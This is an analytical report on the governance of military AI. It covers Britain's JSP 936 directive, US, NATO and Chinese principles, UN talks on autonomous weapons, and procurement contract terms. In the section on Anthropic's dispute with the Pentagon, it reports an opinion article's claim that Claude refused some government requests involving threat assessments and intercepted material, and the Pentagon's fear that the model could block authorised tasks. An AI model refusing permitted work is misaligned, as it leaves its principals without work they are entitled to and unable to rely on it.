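The Ministry does not appear to have published the refreshed policy by mid-November 2026. Its public announcements that year put more emphasis on speed. In June, the Defence Secretary and other leaders sent staff a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, about the need to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. The same month, the government launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI tools to the armed forces. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce will do this safely and responsibly,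 but also gives it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". That phrase leaves open whether the taskforce can skip any steps in JSP 936. If ethical risk assessment counts as a procedural control, projects under the most time pressure could receive less scrutiny than others.

### Criticism and the Ministry's answers

A House of Lords committee that examined AI in weapon systems told the UK government to "proceed with caution" and to ensure proper democratic oversight. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* welcomed the committee's analysis and accepted that AI poses significant challenges in defence. The government also said that the armed forces had to be able to adopt the technology to keep their advantage, and argued that caution was already built into its whole approach.

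JSP 936 gives that answer some substance by setting approval levels and a duty to halt dangerous systems, but it does less for democratic oversight. Senior leaders must review ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions, which the Ministry says will give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Members of Parliament therefore rely on assurances from the ministers whose department they are supposed to scrutinise.

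Campaigners have focused on the use of AI in targeting. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the Ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme meant to help British forces find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on military drones, had drawn attention to the contract notice. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting with AI will inevitably kill more civilians. The Ministry responds by pointing to its policy of context-appropriate human involvement.

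"Inevitably" is too strong. As with any recognition aid, the result depends on whether the error rate falls faster than the number of attacks rises. But the Ministry's reply doesn't address this concern, because a person can be involved in every attack and still have less time for each one. An ethical risk assessment of Asgard would need to estimate how many targets each officer will review and how many errors officers catch at that pace. The Ministry has not said publicly whether it has made such an estimate.

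In a 2026 paper, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 and identified eight areas where teams may find them difficult to follow. These include what counts as adequate evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Their study is an interpretation of the directive's text, so it can show where project teams are likely to struggle but does not measure how often they fail.

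The Ministry had already conceded much of this in its October 2025 report, which says that turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task". It has since given developers more help through the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook is organised around the stages of a system's life and indicates how the Ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it. Even with this guidance, an organisation still needs qualified people to judge the evidence.

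Other critics want more openness. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the government implements its policies. JSP 936 already requires testing, which partly meets the first demand on paper. The demand for transparency has not been met, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests are.

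Cole and Wilkinson also describe a recent agreement that will make the tests more important. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. Combat footage should help with the shortage of realistic examples. But it will be full of Russian equipment and Ukrainian landscapes, so a British system trained on it might do badly elsewhere, as Maven did outside the desert. Under JSP 936, the RAISO must make sure that foreign data meet British policy, and teams must establish where the data came from, including whether the people in the footage were treated lawfully and ethically.

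### What an outsider can check

The first part of JSP 936, the October 2025 report and the panel's minutes are public. They show that the Ministry has written detailed rules, appointed people to oversee them and listened to some criticism. Contract notices show some of what it is buying.

*Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the Ministry's training cards, states that the second part of the directive, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the general public. According to Part 1, the toolkit will provide the framework for assessing risk and identifying novel or contentious uses. Without it, an outsider reading the approval table cannot work out whether a particular targeting aid should be classed as major or severe. The assessments, test results and decisions to tailor or halt are also largely unpublished.

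Freedom of information requests can fill only some of the gaps. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires documents to state clearly if AI helped produce them, but it exempts office tools used for low-risk work. The lack of a central record therefore does not prove a breach, but it would make one difficult to find, even for the Ministry.

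Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a detector fails in fog or against a certain camouflage pattern would exploit the weakness. The Ministry's directive accepts security limits on transparency but says that defence must be seen to be ethical and must be as transparent as those limits allow.

Each year, the Ministry could publish the number of systems in each risk category, how many had separate error rates for different groups, how many teams used tailoring and how many projects it halted. These totals would reveal much less than test results. Suppose one organisation had assessed 50 systems, rated 6 of them severe and halted 2, while another had assessed none. The October report could describe both as having governance that matched their AI activity, but the totals would show the difference. The totals could not show whether the ratings were right. To check that,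 someone with security clearance who did not answer to the project's managers would have to repeat the assessments on a sample of systems.

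## How do other governments and international bodies treat these risks?

Many governments have adopted principles for military AI that resemble Britain's, but Britain is unusual in making the effects on people a separate principle. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), compares nine sets of principles from 2019 to 2025. Nearly all call for action against bias, though none specifies which kinds. The report puts bias and effects on people under one heading, so its comparison doesn't show how many of the nine require a separate assessment of effects on people.

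Most of these texts are declarations, which commit states politically but not legally. They include an American-led Political Declaration from 2023 and the 2024 Blueprint for Action from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI.

The binding rules come from international humanitarian law. The most relevant rule for a state buying military AI is the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty the United States has not ratified. The treaty does not define "new" or "weapon", so lawyers can disagree about whether the duty covers a software update or a program that only recommends targets.

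### The United States, NATO and China

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
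- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The last principle deals with unpredictability by requiring a way to stop a system after it behaves unexpectedly. That works only if someone notices in time, which is difficult when the software gives no sign that it is failing.

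The equitable principle is narrower than human-centricity. If a surveillance program wrongly flagged 10 per cent of civilians in every ethnic group, it would treat the groups equally but endanger civilians in all of them. A British team would still have to consider that danger.

In 2021, NATO allies agreed on six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Its list of principles is close to the American one and has no separate principle on human effects, so Britain sets itself a stricter standard on this point than NATO sets for its members.

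China's wording is closer to human-centricity. In a December 2021 position paper, its government urged countries to put people's wellbeing first in military uses of AI, keep weapons under human control and ensure that operators can suspend them at any time. But the paper is a diplomatic statement and does not set out who must assess a weapon's effects or what evidence they need. Human Rights Watch includes China among 30 countries that have called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and describes China's proposal as a treaty against their use. A ban on use alone would still let states develop and stockpile them.

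| | United States | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | 2020 ethical principles; Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Six principles (2021); AI strategy (revised 2024) | Position paper on military AI (2021) |
| Legal force | The directive binds the Pentagon, which can amend it; the principles are policy | Political commitment | Declaration |
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | No specific commitment |
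| Predictability | Defined uses, realistic testing, ability to switch off | Testing, ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off | Safer, more reliable and more controllable technology |
| Human control | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | Clear human responsibility; appropriate interaction between people and machines | Human control; operators can suspend a weapon at any time |
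| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Put wellbeing first; reduce civilian casualties |
| Equivalent of human-centricity | No | No | Similar language, but no assessment procedure |

### American rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. The weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive also requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which gives the principles more force for these weapons than elsewhere in the department.

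The Trump administration has since changed the policies around the directive. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it is unclear how the Pentagon can apply its existing guidance on responsible AI at the speed it now wants.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's description of future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans currently initiate them, but that American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of war and adversaries' progress.

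The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, mentions a warning against relying too heavily on AI results without human oversight.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement about present practice is compatible with the new doctrine, which describes a possible future. Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily prevent a shift to human monitoring, since monitoring could count as an appropriate level of judgement. But under monitoring, as in the Patriot's auto-fire mode, an operator's hesitation would no longer prevent an attack.

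The directive may change. In early June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September, but as of early December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement or withdrawn the 2020 principles. On the public record, the directive and the principles both remain in force.

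The directive's definitions determine which weapons need its tests and approvals, so a revision to the definitions could weaken the directive even if those requirements stayed the same. For example, if a new definition excluded weapons that a person monitors, fewer weapons would go to senior officials for approval. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update and that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

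The Pentagon is also preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's language model Claude was already part of Maven when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use it. During negotiations for a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from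 sabotage.

Anthropic argues that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. It knows its model better than any customer does, but it also has a reputation to protect. The experiments with simulated crises give its argument some support, because the same model often gave different answers to the same question. However, they tested advice rather than target recognition, so they don't show how often Claude would attack the wrong person.

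The Pentagon argues that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. The Justice Department told the California court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, says Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence.

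Anthropic and the Pentagon are therefore both worried about unpredictability. Anthropic fears that Claude will attack when it should not, while the Pentagon fears that it will refuse when it should help. The Pentagon's concern is more justified for refusals than for the ban on autonomous weapons, because commanders can plan around a ban that a contract states clearly, but an analyst cannot easily foresee that Claude will refuse to summarize an intercepted message.

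The legality of an attack depends partly on whether the commander can foresee its effects, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully leaves open whether it is reliable enough. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic thinks, many of the autonomous attacks the company forbids would be unlawful anyway. If Pentagon tests showed that Claude was reliable enough for a particular task, the restriction would prevent lawful attacks. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about who should judge Claude's reliability. Anthropic can see how the model was built, while the Pentagon knows the mission and is responsible for the result.

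The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California found Hegseth's supply-chain risk designation "illegal and baseless" and said the government had retaliated against a critic. The law in that case defines such a risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems.

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a broader law, by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motives. Judge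 Karen Henderson dissented, and PJ Media reports that she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

Neither ruling, as reported, decides whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The September decision lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, so a supplier's restriction protects people only while the military needs that supplier. Anthropic says it is considering further review.

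### The Red Cross proposal and its opponents

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments rather than suppliers to set the limits on autonomous weapons. It proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only under effective human supervision and within limits on their targets, area of operation and duration. Most of SIPRI's legal experts favoured similar restrictions.

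In 2021 a group of ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, called for a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons without sufficient "predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability", according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

Other governments think existing law is a sufficient basis. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles submitted that year by Britain, the United States and eight others, with prohibitions and other measures based on international humanitarian law. The United States had said in 2021 that it preferred a non-binding text. Its delegation argued that such a text would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

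These governments have a reasonable case against the ban on unpredictable weapons. The law already forbids attacks whose effects a commander cannot limit as the law requires, so the ban might add little. But existing law does not specify how predictable a weapon must be, and states usually decide this in private reviews. A treaty that only repeated the word "sufficiently" would leave the same gap. It would be more useful if it also required minimum tests or obliged states to explain how they had judged a weapon's predictability.

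The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change the law, which now lets armed forces attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon. The Red Cross would restrict, but not necessarily ban, an autonomous munition that destroys a tank and kills its crew of three, because its target is the tank. If the same three soldiers were on foot, the ban would forbid an autonomous attack on them, even on a front line with no civilians nearby.

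Opponents can call this distinction arbitrary, since three soldiers die in both cases. The Red Cross can reply that recognising a tank is much easier than telling whether a man on foot is a fighter, is wounded or is trying to surrender. This is a good reason to treat the weapons differently while machines perform badly at the harder task. If machines became reliable at it, the ban would have to rest on the dignity argument instead.

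### Bias and predictability in the UN talks

Governments discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule. A group of governmental experts has the task of preparing an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

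In March 2024, several states submitted a working paper called *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six sponsors: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, a UNIDIR presentation from that August (Cho, 2024), refers to ten, so others may have joined later. According to Bode (2024), the March session included the group's most substantive discussion of bias up to that point.

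The experts discussed the paper under "risk mitigation and confidence building", thus treating bias as a risk for states to manage rather than a reason to prohibit a weapon. UNIDIR (2024) suggests that states could pay for representative datasets with separate data on women and men, audit their systems, train developers and operators, and examine the effects of gender in legal reviews. Bode argues that technical measures are not enough because bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. For example, auditing a system's errors would not address an army's choice to watch one community more closely than another.

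Mexico's delegation wanted states to prevent bias rather than reduce it. SIPRI considers it impossible to remove bias completely, so a strict duty to prevent it might rule out many systems. A duty to reduce bias would be easier to meet, but a state could claim to have met it after a very small improvement. A fixed limit on error rates for each group would avoid both problems, though governments would have to agree on the groups, the limit and the tests.

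The group's chair collected possible rules in a draft called the rolling text. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) criticises that version for lacking a clear duty to understand a weapon's effects and for its weak treatment of bias in weapons that target people.

The chair's text also had a narrower scope than human-centricity. Reaching Critical Will reported in 2024 that the text did not mention ethics or human rights law, and that many delegations objected. The law of war mainly governs how forces fight, while human rights law also covers surveillance, such as a drone filming villagers for months without ever attacking them.

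India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed central parts of the proposals that year. The experts still agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the November 2026 Review Conference, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

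The states compromised by giving the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start treaty negotiations at once. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

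That vote put pressure on the opponents but created no obligation. The conference now requires the experts to develop an instrument rather than only its elements, but it did not create a new duty to test for bias or to make weapons predictable. States can continue to use autonomous weapons under existing law, and the experts' recommendations may still be non-binding when their mandate ends in 2028.

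### Putting principles into contracts

Goussac and Boulanin argue that when governments buy AI, they can make their principles binding on suppliers without a treaty, because many design decisions that affect responsible use are part of the purchase.

The report identifies three requirements for buyers. They need to ask whether the task needs AI at all, be able to test a supplier's claims independently, through their own experts or trusted outsiders, and have clear rules on who is responsible for each decision. The report also recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods.

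Suppose an army wants software that recognises armed people in drone footage. A contract for "reliable and unbiased" software would give neither side a clear test. A more useful contract could include these terms:

- The supplier states the landscapes, weather and sensors for which it designed the software.
- Independent testers measure false alarms and misses for each relevant group, using images the supplier has not seen.
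- The army rejects the software if any group's error rate exceeds an agreed limit.
- The supplier reports every retraining, and the army decides whether to repeat the tests and the legal review.
- The supplier must correct the software, or the army may end the contract, if performance in use falls below the limit.

Such terms raise the cost of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of civilians, testers must run it on about 300 independent images of civilians without a false alarm. If the contract sets this requirement separately for four groups in three landscapes, they need about 3,600 images. Finding suitable new images after every retraining is expensive, though running the software on them is cheap.

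The United States planned contract terms of this kind before its current push for speed. Its 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for standard language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do if the military could not use a product in line with the ethical principles. In August 2023, the Pentagon began its Replicator programme, which aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The programme used a purchasing method that avoids lengthy federal rules, but officials said the existing policies on ethical AI applied to it. Goussac and Boulanin find that public documents do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough review.

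Ukraine has gone further in letting front-line units choose their own equipment. They can buy directly from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, on an online market run by Brave1, a state programme. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Units get equipment quickly this way and can tell manufacturers what went wrong, but they cannot easily measure how often a drone misidentifies civilians. The central review therefore has to cover that before a product is listed.

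Britain's procurement reforms also favour early delivery. The Ministry of Defence plans to field a basic version of a system and improve it in stages, with a limit of three years for digital programmes. This could help with unpredictability if each stage includes tests in new conditions and someone has the power to stop the next stage, but it could make the problem worse if the first version goes into combat before anyone has tested it in combat conditions. In November 2025 the Ministry launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin's description of the pilot doesn't mention bias, so a buyer may need a separate test for it.

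Smaller states may find it hard to get such terms from a powerful supplier. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that buying military AI can make a state dependent on the supplier, and advises states to settle before signing how they will audit the system, report incidents and retire it safely. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that commercial secrecy and buyers' need for technical knowledge are further obstacles. They also say it is hard to tell how states that have sped up their purchases are applying their promises on responsible AI, so a published principle is weak evidence that a contract contains any of these terms.
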